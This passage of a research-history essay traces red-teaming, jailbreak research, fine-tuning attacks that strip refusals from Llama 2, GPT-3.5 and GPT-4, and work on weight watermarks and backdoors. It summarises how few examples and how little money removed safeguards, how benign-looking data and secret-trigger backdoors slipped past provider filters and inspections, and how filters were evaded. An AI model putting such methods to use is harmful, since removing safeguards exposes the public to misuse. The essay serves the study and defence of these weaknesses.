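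The attackers in that project were trying to fool a classifier, but the following year Facebook had attackers target the chatbot itself. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to chat with a bot for 14 turns and try to goad it into unsafe replies. The resulting 5,784 conversations contained 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of those, roughly 10,000, came from the bots.

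Xu and colleagues also trained a chatbot to change the subject when a conversation turned offensive. They called this "baked-in" safety and preferred it to a separate filter, partly because anyone who downloads an open-source chatbot can remove the filter. So by late 2020 a commercial laboratory had trained chatbots to avoid harmful output and paid people to make them produce it, using any messages they chose. The laboratory's stated aim was to build engaging chatbots that don't use offensive language.

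### Safety teams take up red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its faults before somebody else does. Facebook's crowdworkers were already doing this, but people can write only a limited number of attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), working mostly at DeepMind, had a language model write half a million questions. They sent these to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

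Training the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies raised the rate. The most aggressive version succeeded over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked very well. Automated attackers in general tend to repeat one successful trick, which is a problem for developers who want to know about all of them.

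The 3.7% figure comes from the classifier, and Perez and colleagues warned that such classifiers are often inaccurate. If theirs wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless replies, about 4,800 of the 18,444 flagged replies would be false alarms.

The motive for the paper is hard to classify. Geoffrey Irving, one of its authors, was already known for work on AI alignment, but the introduction is about Tay, misinformation and leaks of personal data. The classifier that judged the outputs was trained on Facebook's crowdworker conversations. A reader who knew nothing about the authors would probably take the paper for a continuation of Facebook's project.

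Anthropic, whose founders were openly worried about catastrophic risk, again used human attackers, but on a larger scale. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic compared four types of model: a plain language model, one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that generated several replies and used only the best-scoring, and one trained further using people's ratings of replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size.

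This result was encouraging, because RLHF became the usual method of safety training and models kept growing. But it covered attacks that people typed by hand, and it came a year before researchers showed what automated optimisation could do. Anthropic also released all the attacks for others to study, and they ranged from offensive language to subtler, non-violent unethical content.

### Redwood's injury classifier

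The project most explicitly concerned with catastrophe studied injuries in fan fiction. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, wanted to practise making a system that never fails in some specified way. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a model three sentences of a story and asked for a fourth that didn't injure any character. A classifier checked each sentence and rejected it if it might describe an injury. Injury stood in for catastrophe because ordinary people can recognise it and small models can handle the concept fairly well.

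Redwood assumed that people could recognise any failure they were shown, but that checking every output of a widely used system would cost too much. The classifier therefore had to learn from a limited number of human judgments. Contractors wrote stories with injuries that the classifier missed, and Redwood retrained it on those stories. In later rounds, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, and the contractors got a tool that highlighted the words that influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

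Contractors with the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a story that fooled the classifier before this training, and 26 minutes afterwards. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the second figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). Ordinary testing would not have revealed the improvement, because the original and final classifiers each missed 2 injuries out of 2,447 on typical stories.

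Doubling the time an attacker needs is a real gain, but it falls far short of a system that never fails, since 26 minutes of a contractor's work is cheap. Ziegler and colleagues called the work exploratory and said they had not eliminated failures.

Some critics in the safety community thought the project repeated existing mainstream research. People had already written examples to fool then-current models for datasets such as Adversarial NLI and Dynabench, and one critic guessed that perhaps a hundred papers had used some version of the idea before Redwood did. Ziegler and colleagues cited both datasets and described their approach as most similar to that of Dinan and colleagues. In both projects, attackers targeted a classifier by writing the kind of text it was supposed to catch.

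The project's defenders accepted the comparison but denied that the project duplicated earlier work. Most earlier projects had chosen tasks on which models failed easily, while Redwood started from a task where failures were already rare and tried to make them rarer. Someone who worked on the project recalled beating a Dynabench model by hand in about ten minutes but needing the special tool to beat Redwood's.

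A more interesting defence was that Redwood cared only about failures the model was competent to avoid. For example, a story might describe damage to a character's mitochondria in terms that only a biologist would recognise as an injury. A classifier that doesn't know the biology will miss the injury, but on this view that failure doesn't matter. The worrying failures are those where the model knows enough to recognise the injury and lets the sentence through anyway. It might be possible to eliminate those failures even if it is impossible to eliminate every error.

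If Redwood had built this into its tests, it would have had a new threat model, because this changes what counts as a successful attack. But the published measurements count any injury that the classifier labels safe, regardless of what the model knew, and the person who offered this defence admitted that the distinction had not been very clear in practice. On the published evidence, Redwood had a new reason for the research and a higher standard of reliability, but assumed much the same attacker as Facebook did.

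One critic argued that if Redwood's project counted as alignment research, then researchers at Meta who had no interest in catastrophic risk had been doing alignment research too. One of the project's defenders readily agreed.

### Three papers from the summer of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people were using chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. Users began sharing jailbreaks online almost immediately. In June and July 2023, three papers made jailbreaking a research problem.

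In *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?*, the earliest paper in this section, Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked whether a model trained to be helpful and harmless stays that way when the user is an adversary. The automated text attacks available at the time mostly failed, but the researchers showed that this was weak evidence of safety. They built test cases in which exhaustive search had already found a working input, and the attacks usually missed it. Models that also accepted images were much easier to break, because the old methods for altering images still worked.

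In *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?*, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. Training a model to follow instructions can conflict with training it to refuse, and a model's abilities can extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered. Attacks based on these ideas required only the ability to send prompts, and they succeeded against GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude on every request in a set taken from the developers' red-teaming.

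In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues found strings of text, mostly gibberish, that could be added to many different harmful requests to make a model comply. On Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, the method worked for 99 of 100 harmful requests. Strings found on open models also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have. When the researchers could try several strings per request, the success rate was about 87% on GPT-3.5 and 47% on GPT-4, but only 2% on Claude 2.

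Much of this had precedents. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues reported short strings that work on any input and carry over to other models. The main novelties were the target, a model trained to refuse, and an attacker who wants the forbidden content for its own sake. Unlike ad hoc jailbreaks on social media, the three papers also gave other researchers requests to test and success rates to beat.

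The researchers are hard to place on either side of the dispute. Carlini came from computer security. Steinhardt had long worked on AI safety, while his co-author Haghtalab is a learning theorist. Zou was affiliated with both Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. Kolter, also at Carnegie Mellon, had worked on certified defences for image classifiers. Groups with different motives published the three papers within about five weeks, after chatbots had become famous. This looks like multiple discovery, and it suggests that the arrival of popular chatbots mattered more than the researchers' particular concerns.

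### Deciding what counts as harmful

Every number in this section depends on a judge, and the judges differ a lot. Xu and colleagues had each worker guess what share of the population would find a reply unsafe, then asked three other people to check the label. Gehman and colleagues used a program because they had too much text for people to read. The program's ratings matched their own judgments on 88% of a sample of human writing but only 80% of a sample from GPT-2. They also noted that such detectors tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority group, including a sentence as plain as "I'm a gay man".

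Jailbreak researchers at first used an even cruder test, counting an attack as a success if the reply contained no stock phrases of refusal. Rambling or useless instructions pass this test as easily as real help. Most researchers now use another language model as the judge. This is cheap and can account for meaning, but Rando and colleagues list several problems with it. Many such judges still classify any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool them. A defence that filters outputs with something similar to the judge can also get a nearly perfect score while missing the same cases as the judge.

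Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Using human judges doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone with no knowledge of explosives can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. An attack that produces a convincing but useless recipe has arguably not succeeded.

Researchers also have no agreed list of harms. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, though some developers never trained their models to avoid it. These models get lower robustness scores even if nobody attacks them. Schwinn and colleagues recommend measuring each kind of harm separately, so that a single score doesn't mix weak defences with deliberate choices about what a model may say. This seems sensible, especially for readers concerned about catastrophic risk, because a model could improve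 its overall score by becoming more polite while remaining just as likely to help with a weapon.

### Robustness to prompts in 2026

Rando and colleagues gave the 2026 conference version of their paper a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, but the text is more measured. They grant that newer models may generally be harder to attack. They distinguish this from worst-case robustness, which they say has barely improved, and note that most models still produce harmful content under attack. Much of the research they cite dates from 2024 and 2025, so their judgment is better evidence about the methods of those years than about any particular model released in 2026.

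Both halves of that assessment can be true. Suppose a developer blocks 99 of 100 known jailbreaks. A casual user will notice a large improvement, but an attacker who can try all 100 will still get through. The defender's condition must hold for every x, so one working prompt violates it.

No single success rate can describe how well these attacks work, because the strongest attackers are still people, and their results depend on how skilled they are and how much time they spend. Companies also change their models and filters without announcing it, so a rate measured in March may not hold in June, and nobody outside the company can retest the earlier version.

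## Attackers who can fine-tune the model

An attacker who can fine-tune a model can train its refusals away and then ask for what they want in plain words, without having to find a new way past the refusals each time the developer blocks the last one, as an attacker who relies on prompts must.

### Why retraining became worth studying

Retraining a classifier is pointless as an attack unless the attacker can retrain the deployed copy, in which case the attack is trivial. A pirate who wants to stream a boxing match could download a copy of the platform's copyright filter and train it to approve everything, but the platform's own copy would still block the stream. If the pirate could somehow retrain the platform's copy, it would approve the stream.

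Researchers did study a weaker kind of interference with training, called poisoning. To corrupt a model, an attacker slips bad examples into the data its developer collects. Rando and colleagues cite work on this from 2011. The attacker usually controls only a small part of the data, and the victims are the model's owner and its users.

Someone who fine-tunes a language model may want to use its output themselves. A private copy that gives instructions for a weapon is as useful to that person as a public one, and the eventual victims may never have used the model.

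Fine-tuning helps an attacker only if the model then answers dangerous questions beyond those in the fine-tuning data. An attacker who had to write out the answer to every such question would learn nothing from the model. A convincing experiment therefore has to test the fine-tuned model on requests that were not in that data and check that its answers are still competent.

### The attacker's objective

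Peter Henderson, then at Stanford, had already worked on models that resist retraining for harmful purposes. He was also one of the researchers, mostly at American universities, who set out the attack on 5 October 2023. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, described an attacker who is allowed to fine-tune a safety-trained model and wants to remove its safeguards. The attacker writes m training examples, each with a system prompt s (standing instructions to the model), a user's message u and the answer a that the model should learn to give. Training then solves this problem:

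minimise over Δθ the sum, for i = 1 to m, of −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the original weights, Δθ is the change that training makes to them, and p is the probability that the changed model assigns to the wanted answer. The quantity −log p is large when p is small. For example, the first word of an answer adds 6.9 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, but only 0.1 once the probability reaches 90%. Training therefore acts most strongly on the answers that the model is least likely to give.

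A company that fine-tunes a model to write in its house style minimises the same sum, and only the choice of examples distinguishes an attack from this ordinary use. In the norm-bounded game, the attacker chose a small change δ to one image. Here the attacker changes the model itself, which affects every later answer, and no ε limits the size of the change.

Qi and colleagues considered both attackers who download a model's weights and attackers who fine-tune it through a provider's interface. Customers using an interface never see the weights or how fine-tuning changes them, and in 2023 OpenAI let them control only the training examples and the number of passes over those examples. Qi and colleagues assumed that the attacker uses the standard training method in both cases, so all of the attacker's skill goes into the examples.

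In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) called the interface "gray-box" access. They wrote that most research on attacking language models had assumed the attacker either had the weights or could only send text and read the replies, while companies were selling access between these two levels.

### Ten examples and twenty cents

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface and the smallest Llama 2 chat model (7 billion parameters) using its weights directly. They took their harmful training examples from the attacks that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers and released. They then sent each fine-tuned model 330 new requests covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that got a 5.

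Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for five passes raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8% of the 330 requests. OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for the training. Using 100 examples raised the rate only to 91.8%. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to about 80% with 50 or 100. Qi and colleagues gave the original and altered models the same system prompt, so the training accounts for the difference.

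OpenAI screened training data at the time, but its filter stopped none of the 100 harmful examples. The researchers also wrote ten examples with no harmful content, which trained the model to play an unconditionally obedient character. Fine-tuning on these raised the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0% to 87.3%. Neither the screening tools nor GPT-4 flagged them, though GPT-4 had flagged all of the openly harmful examples.

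A provider could instead test each finished model before handing it over. To see whether an attacker's model could pass such a test, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. The harmfulness rate was 4.2% on requests without the phrase and 63.3% on requests with it. An inspector who didn't know the phrase would have found the model almost as safe as the original.

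### Open models from five organisations

A day before that paper, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory released *Shadow Alignment*, which reported similar results for open-weight models. They trained eight models from five organisations on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, which took about one hour on one graphics processor (GPU). They tested three kinds of request that were absent from the training data, including requests for malicious software. The two Llama 2 models in the study gave harmful answers to 98.5% and 99.5% of these requests. The training data contained only single-question exchanges in English, but the models also gave harmful answers in longer conversations and in French and Chinese.

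Yang and colleagues also checked that the altered models could still answer ordinary questions, do school mathematics and understand written passages. They argued that safety-trained chat models were a better target than the raw models they came from, which are poor at following instructions. Meta had also released the raw versions of Llama 2, so an attacker who wanted a Llama 2 model without refusals could have started from one of those. Removing the safety training from a chat model mainly saved the attacker the work of building a competent assistant.

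Hobbyists had already built such assistants and published them as "uncensored" models. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) compared the best-ranked of these with their own model of the same name, an altered version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. On 520 harmful instructions, the original chat model refused 99.03%, the hobbyists' model 13.26% and BadLlama 2.11%. Given three tries at each instruction, BadLlama refused none.

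The work came from a summer programme that trains people in AI alignment research. *unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023) first described it on 12 October 2023 and put the cost at about $160. The full paper, released on 31 October, gave an upper limit of $200. Renting the computers to train the 13-billion-parameter model from scratch would have cost about $553,000 at the same hourly rate, more than 2,700 times as much. Meta had hired over 350 people for just the first stage of its safety training.

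On the same day, members of the group released *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), which covered the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters. Low-rank adaptation let them fine-tune it on one GPU for less than $200. Of the 783 harmful requests they wrote as a test, the original model refused 744 and the fine-tuned model refused 5. The fine-tuned model scored 0.63 on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, compared with 0.62 for the original, so the training had not made it noticeably less capable.

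Lermen and colleagues also tried a simple jailbreak on the original Llama 2 models. These refused 35% to 55% of the 520 instructions, while the fine-tuned models with the same jailbreak refused none. Fine-tuning was therefore much more reliable than that prompt, though the comparison doesn't include the stronger jailbreaks of 2023.

A model can answer a request without giving any useful help, and refusal counts don't capture this. Gade and colleagues therefore also had a person rate how helpful the answers were, and BadLlama's averaged between moderately and very helpful. But none of these experiments established how much the altered models would have helped someone plan a large-scale attack. Lermen and colleagues described the misuse risks of models at the time as limited.

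The two groups drew different lessons from similar results. Yang and colleagues praised open models and asked developers to protect them better. Gade, Ladish and Lermen presented their work as a case against releasing weights, and the later papers recommended that developers assess the risk of fine-tuning before releasing anything. Lermen and colleagues pointed out that Meta's Llama 2 paper described the model's safety training and testing at length but did not discuss attackers who can fine-tune it.

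### GPT-4 and OpenAI's filter

In late 2023, GPT-4 was the most capable widely available model, and OpenAI was starting to let selected users fine-tune it. Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested the model for *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), as part of a red-teaming project with OpenAI. Open Philanthropy partly funded the researchers, who worked at the University of Illinois and Stanford and released their results on 9 November.

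Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 harmful requests and answers, then tested it on 59 other harmful requests. The original model had complied with four of the 59 (6.8%), and three of those four, such as a request for an article promoting gambling, arguably broke no rule. The fine-tuned model complied with 94.9%. Its MMLU score fell only from 0.820 to 0.813.

A weaker model without safeguards had written the training answers, so the result suggests that an attacker doesn't need expert knowledge to remove the safeguards from a more knowledgeable model. Zhan and colleagues estimated the whole cost at under $245, including about $180 for writing and sorting the examples. Qi and colleagues had left that work out of their 20 cents, so the two figures can't be compared directly to judge how hard GPT-4 was to attack.

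OpenAI responded by filtering some harmful prompts, though the group's training examples still passed at the time. OpenAI's filter blocked the same examples when Pelrine and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, tried them for a paper released on 21 December. It also rejected sets of 10 and 100 openly harmful examples drawn from another source.

It accepted 100 questions with answers that a public dataset labelled safe, and training on these raised GPT-4's harmfulness rate from 0.8% to 71.2%. Training on two other harmless datasets, one after the other, raised it to 80.8%. To get these rates, the researchers wrote the opening of each answer for the model, which did not work on the original GPT-4. Without that opening, the model trained on the two datasets gave harmful answers only 3.5% of the time, so a provider that tested it with ordinary requests would probably have thought it safe.

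Rates from different papers are hard to compare for the same reason. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 had a harmfulness rate of 63.7% in this study and 1.8% in the study by Qi and colleagues. The two groups used different requests and prompted the model in different ways, so the rise within each study is more informative than the final rate.

Pelrine and colleagues also considered an attacker who wants to deceive the model's users. They mixed 15 hostile and conspiratorial answers about Hillary Clinton into 2,269 ordinary examples, less than 1% of the total. The resulting GPT-4 disparaged her even in response to neutral questions. This is closer to the older idea of poisoning, because the victim is whoever trusts the finished model. It could also happen without the developer's knowledge if the training data includes conversations supplied by users.

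### What the attack removes

Ten short conversations cannot contain the answers to 330 unrelated requests, so the models must already have had most of the knowledge they used. Safety training had therefore taught them to withhold this knowledge without removing it. This is the firmest conclusion from the experiments, and it does not depend on any theory of how refusal works inside the model.

Qi and colleagues went a little further and called the effects of safety training "relatively surface-level". They pointed out that their ten-example attack on Llama 2 took just five gradient steps, or five adjustments to the weights. The number of steps is weak evidence by itself, because one step can change every weight in the model and an attacker with the weights can make each step larger. Stronger evidence is that the altered models lost their refusals across many subjects but kept almost all of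 their measured general ability. This would be surprising if refusal were closely connected to everything else the models had learned.

Researchers have suggested several explanations for why fine-tuning weakens safety training. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new. Another is that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so training that rewards compliance weakens refusal. Pelrine and colleagues cite a third idea, from Jain and co-workers, that fine-tuning adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay mostly unchanged. On this view, safety training adds a cautious wrapper, and further fine-tuning replaces it.

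Later measurements give some support to the forgetting explanation. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu et al., 2024) describes experiments in which researchers safety-trained a raw Llama 2 model themselves, so they knew exactly which safety examples it had learned from. They then fine-tuned it to judge whether film reviews were positive, with varying amounts of harmful data mixed in. As the harmful share rose, the model became worse at reproducing those safety examples.

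They also compared the numbers inside the network before and after the attack. For a safety example x, the drift is

‖h_after(x) − h_before(x)‖

where h(x) is the output of the network's attention layers, the parts that combine information from different words. The drift grew along with the harmful share and the number of harmful answers. At the same time, the model became more likely to produce harmful answers that it had never seen in training, so it was both forgetting its safety lessons and getting better at what they had suppressed.

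The fact that these quantities rise together doesn't show which one causes the others, and Huang and colleagues call the drift only a plausible reason. Their model was also trained on only 1,000 safety examples, while Yang and colleagues report roughly 100,000 for Llama 2's chat models. Safety training on so few examples may be easier to forget. But commercial models with far more safety training failed the same kind of test, so more training of the same sort was evidently not enough.

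### Losing safeguards by accident

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on popular datasets that nobody had designed as an attack. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. These are the harmfulness rates before and after a single pass over each dataset:

| Training data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
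| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Dolly | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 18.8% |

Accidental losses of safety are much smaller than those from deliberate attacks, but they may affect far more people. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a tutoring chatbot for high-school students. The company starts with a model that has passed its safety tests, trains it on lessons and has no reason to suspect that it now answers requests it used to refuse.

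This finding doesn't depend on an attacker, so strictly speaking it doesn't belong to any threat model. It still matters to the claim about safety researchers, because it is new evidence of how fragile safeguards are and it came from a largely academic team. The remedies also differ, because a company that loses safeguards by accident will accept extra safety examples in its training data or a warning from the provider, while an attacker will try to get around both.

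Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always make a model much more harmful. Pelrine and colleagues trained GPT-4 on 1,000 Alpaca examples, and its harmfulness rate rose only from 0.8% to 1.3%. Huang and colleagues report that training on film reviews alone also had little effect on harmful answers. Film reviews may have less effect than Alpaca because every Alpaca example shows a user asking for something and getting it, while a film-review example only teaches the model to output a label. This doesn't explain why Alpaca made GPT-3.5 more harmful but barely changed GPT-4. Both results are also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the wrapper theory, in which any new training should replace the cautious wrapper.

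Qi and colleagues also found that larger weight updates and smaller training batches generally did more damage to Llama 2's safeguards, while more passes over the data did not always do so. In both models, safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the others, so a provider that checks only a few kinds of request could miss the damage.

An attacker can also exploit the accidental effect by searching for harmless examples that are especially damaging to a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues predicted this in 2023. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that unusual but non-toxic examples can erode safeguards about as much as openly harmful ones. A filter for harmful content will not catch them. The survey also links these results to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave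 badly in unrelated situations.

### How recent papers define the attacker

By 2026 this threat model had a standard form. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, write the customer's data as a mixture:

D_user = (1 − p) D_B + p D_H

The attacker controls only the data uploaded for fine-tuning, which mixes ordinary data for the customer's task (D_B) with harmful data (D_H). The provider has to prepare the model without knowing the harmful share, p. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of such providers and rules out any change to the model's design or training method.

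Huang and colleagues say that the first papers on harmful fine-tuning did not explicitly construct a threat model, and that their survey does. This is unfair to Qi and colleagues, whose paper has a section on the attacker's abilities and goal. The survey did add the mixture of harmful and harmless data, where p is the harmful share, and a fuller account of what the defender controls. It also treats harmless fine-tuning as the special case p = 0 and counts careless customers as unintentional attackers. This is mathematically neat, but it groups those customers with people who intend harm. *Antibody* (2026) also allows for harmful data that a customer includes by mistake.

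The attacker's motive has changed more than the formula. Lermen and colleagues worried about people who might use future models for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Huang and colleagues describe a customer who corrupts a model to get the provider into legal trouble, and *Surgery* (2026) stresses the provider's liability for harmful outputs. Researchers can test a defence the same way for either motive, but fewer offensive replies are a clear improvement only if the worry is liability.

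Many of these papers also test old models. Akram and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was more than three years old when they published. They compared defences on ten prompts with one training run each, and they describe their result as a pattern rather than a firm finding. Such work can suggest ideas for defences, but it cannot show whether a model released in 2026 loses its safeguards when fine-tuned.

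### Whether current models still fail

Experiments that combined fine-tuning with jailbreaks provide better evidence on commercial models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this combination produced near-maximum harmfulness scores on nearly all the leading models tested from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Mixing a very small share of harmful data into ordinary examples was enough to get past the providers' filters. The survey also describes attackers who encode harmful examples so that a filter cannot read them, and others who upload data only to see the loss figures that the fine-tuning interface returns, which they use to design better prompts.

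Providers screen training data, and error messages that customers posted in early 2026 suggest that OpenAI also tests whether a finished model still refuses harmful requests. But OpenAI told developers on 7 May 2026 that it is closing its fine-tuning interface. According to the email quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, active customers can train models until 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

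The passages that customers quoted give no safety reason, and one customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Even so, the decision removes this route of attack more completely than any filter has. OpenAI had already kept its newest models off the service. In May, according to a customer in another forum thread, the service offered only versions of GPT-4.1 and an older reasoning model, o4-mini. Outsiders have therefore had no public way to find out whether fine-tuning would remove the safeguards from OpenAI's best models.

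Anyone can still run the experiment on open-weight models, and the cost has fallen sharply. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safeguards from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in 5 minutes for under $0.50, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. Newer methods are faster still. The changes fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people can add to their own copies of the model without repeating the training.

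Researchers have proposed many defences since then, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can defeat those it tested. Fine-tuning may also no longer be the easiest way to remove a model's safeguards. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes a free tool that edits a model's weights directly. Reporters used it to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware, and the tool's creator said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

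An attacker's gain from fine-tuning depends on the model. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that, among Llama 3 models with their safeguards removed, the larger ones showed more dangerous capabilities. At the prices in *Badllama 3*, attacking the large model instead of the small one costs about two dollars more.

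## Attackers who hold the weights

Security researchers have long considered attackers who have a copy of the model, which they call white-box access. In the norm-bounded game, the attacker used the weights to plan changes to an image but did not change the weights. Someone who has downloaded or stolen a language model can also change its weights and run the modified model in private.

With J again as the judge of replies, an attacker who only reads the weights θ needs an input x for which

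J(f_θ(x)) = harmful

An attacker who tampers also chooses new weights θ′, and needs

J(f_θ′(x)) = harmful, where getting from θ to θ′ costs no more than C

Without the limit C, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker with unlimited money could ignore the published model and train a harmful one from scratch. Cost limits the attack here as ε did for images, and much of the work on this threat model is about how to measure that cost.

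### Watermarks and their removal

Some of the first researchers to define an attacker who edits a model's weights were worried about piracy. Training a large image classifier could take weeks, and a company that sold or shared one might later want to prove that a copy was its own. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai et al., 2017) proposed hiding a string of bits in the weights to mark ownership.

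The owner keeps a secret table of random numbers, X. To read bit j from a layer's weights w, the owner computes

b_j = 1 if Σᵢ X_ji wᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

While the classifier trains, an extra term in its loss pushes each of these sums to the correct side of zero. In the main experiments each of 256 bits depended on 576 numbers, so changing one of those numbers could do little damage.

Uchida and colleagues expected attackers to fine-tune the model or compress it. They thought fine-tuning was the more feasible attack because it takes far fewer resources than training a new model. The watermark survived fine-tuning with no wrong bits, even on a different image dataset. It still had no wrong bits after the researchers deleted the smallest 65% of the watermarked layer's weights, and had two after they deleted 80%. Embedding a second watermark over the first did more damage, making 30.9% of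 the bits wrong in the most vulnerable layer, compared with the 50% expected from random bits.

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, gave this attacker a formal definition in the style of cryptography. Their mark is a set of odd answers. The owner trains the classifier to give arbitrary labels to 100 secret abstract pictures, and can later show that a suspected copy gives the same labels. The attacker receives the marked model, knows how the marking works, and may alter the model in any way that a realistic amount of computing allows. The attacker wins by producing a model M̃ for which

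accuracy(M̃) ≈ accuracy(M) and Verify(M̃) = 0

Here M is the original, unmarked model, and Verify returns 1 if it finds the mark and 0 otherwise. If "watermark" is replaced with "refusal", this is very close to the later threat model for language models, in which the attacker has the weights, can retrain them, must keep the model useful, and wants to remove one behaviour that the owner trained into it.

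Adi and colleagues also had to deal with an attacker who discards the marked model and trains a new one. They required that removing the mark take at least as long as starting again. More precisely, if some procedure removes the mark in time t and leaves an accurate model, the same procedure must also produce an accurate model in time t from any other starting point. Researchers worried about misuse adopted a similar standard four years later.

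In the experiments, the attacker had as much data and training time as the owner. Marks the owner put in from the start of training survived four kinds of fine-tuning almost intact, while marks added to a finished classifier did worse, and much worse in one test. The researchers then retrained two marked classifiers on a different image collection. These still gave 72% and 62% of the secret labels, compared with 7% and 1% for models that had never been marked.

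Later tests were less favourable. *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (2018) rated Uchida's scheme robust to fine-tuning, but not Adi and colleagues' scheme. *REFIT* (2019) showed that fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning-rate schedule could remove several types of watermark, even when the attacker had little training data.

Watermarks have an advantage over refusals because they can be kept secret. Adi and colleagues promised persistence only against attackers who don't know the secret pictures, and noted that anyone who learns them can remove the watermark by retraining the model on them. A chatbot's refusals can't be secret, because the requests it refuses are the ones the attacker wants it to answer, so the attacker can train it on requests of that kind. This may partly explain why some watermarks survived as much fine-tuning as there had been original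 training, while ten examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The watermark researchers had defined a very similar attacker years earlier, but their defences probably wouldn't have worked for refusals.

### Backdoors and restricted models

Fine-tuning was also central to research on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a trigger. Here the attacker supplies the weights and the victim fine-tunes them. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier to mistake stop signs with a particular sticker for speed-limit signs. When they retrained a backdoored network for another task, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

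*Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes a defence that removes part of the network and then fine-tunes the rest. In most cases, this eliminated backdoors meant to produce one particular wrong answer. Against a traffic-sign backdoor meant to produce any wrong answer, it cut the attacker's success rate from 99% to 29%.

Attackers then looked for backdoors that would survive fine-tuning. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) reports success rates as high as 100% after the victim fine-tuned the model, even when the attacker had no access to the victim's data or training settings. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), fine-tuning removes backdoors in a network's higher layers, near the output, but not those in the first layers.

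By 2021, academic researchers knew that fine-tuning removes some trained behaviours but not others, and had some idea of where in the network the durable ones are. They had learned this by studying behaviours that an attacker wanted to survive fine-tuning. A developer who wants refusals to survive an attacker's fine-tuning faces much the same technical problem.

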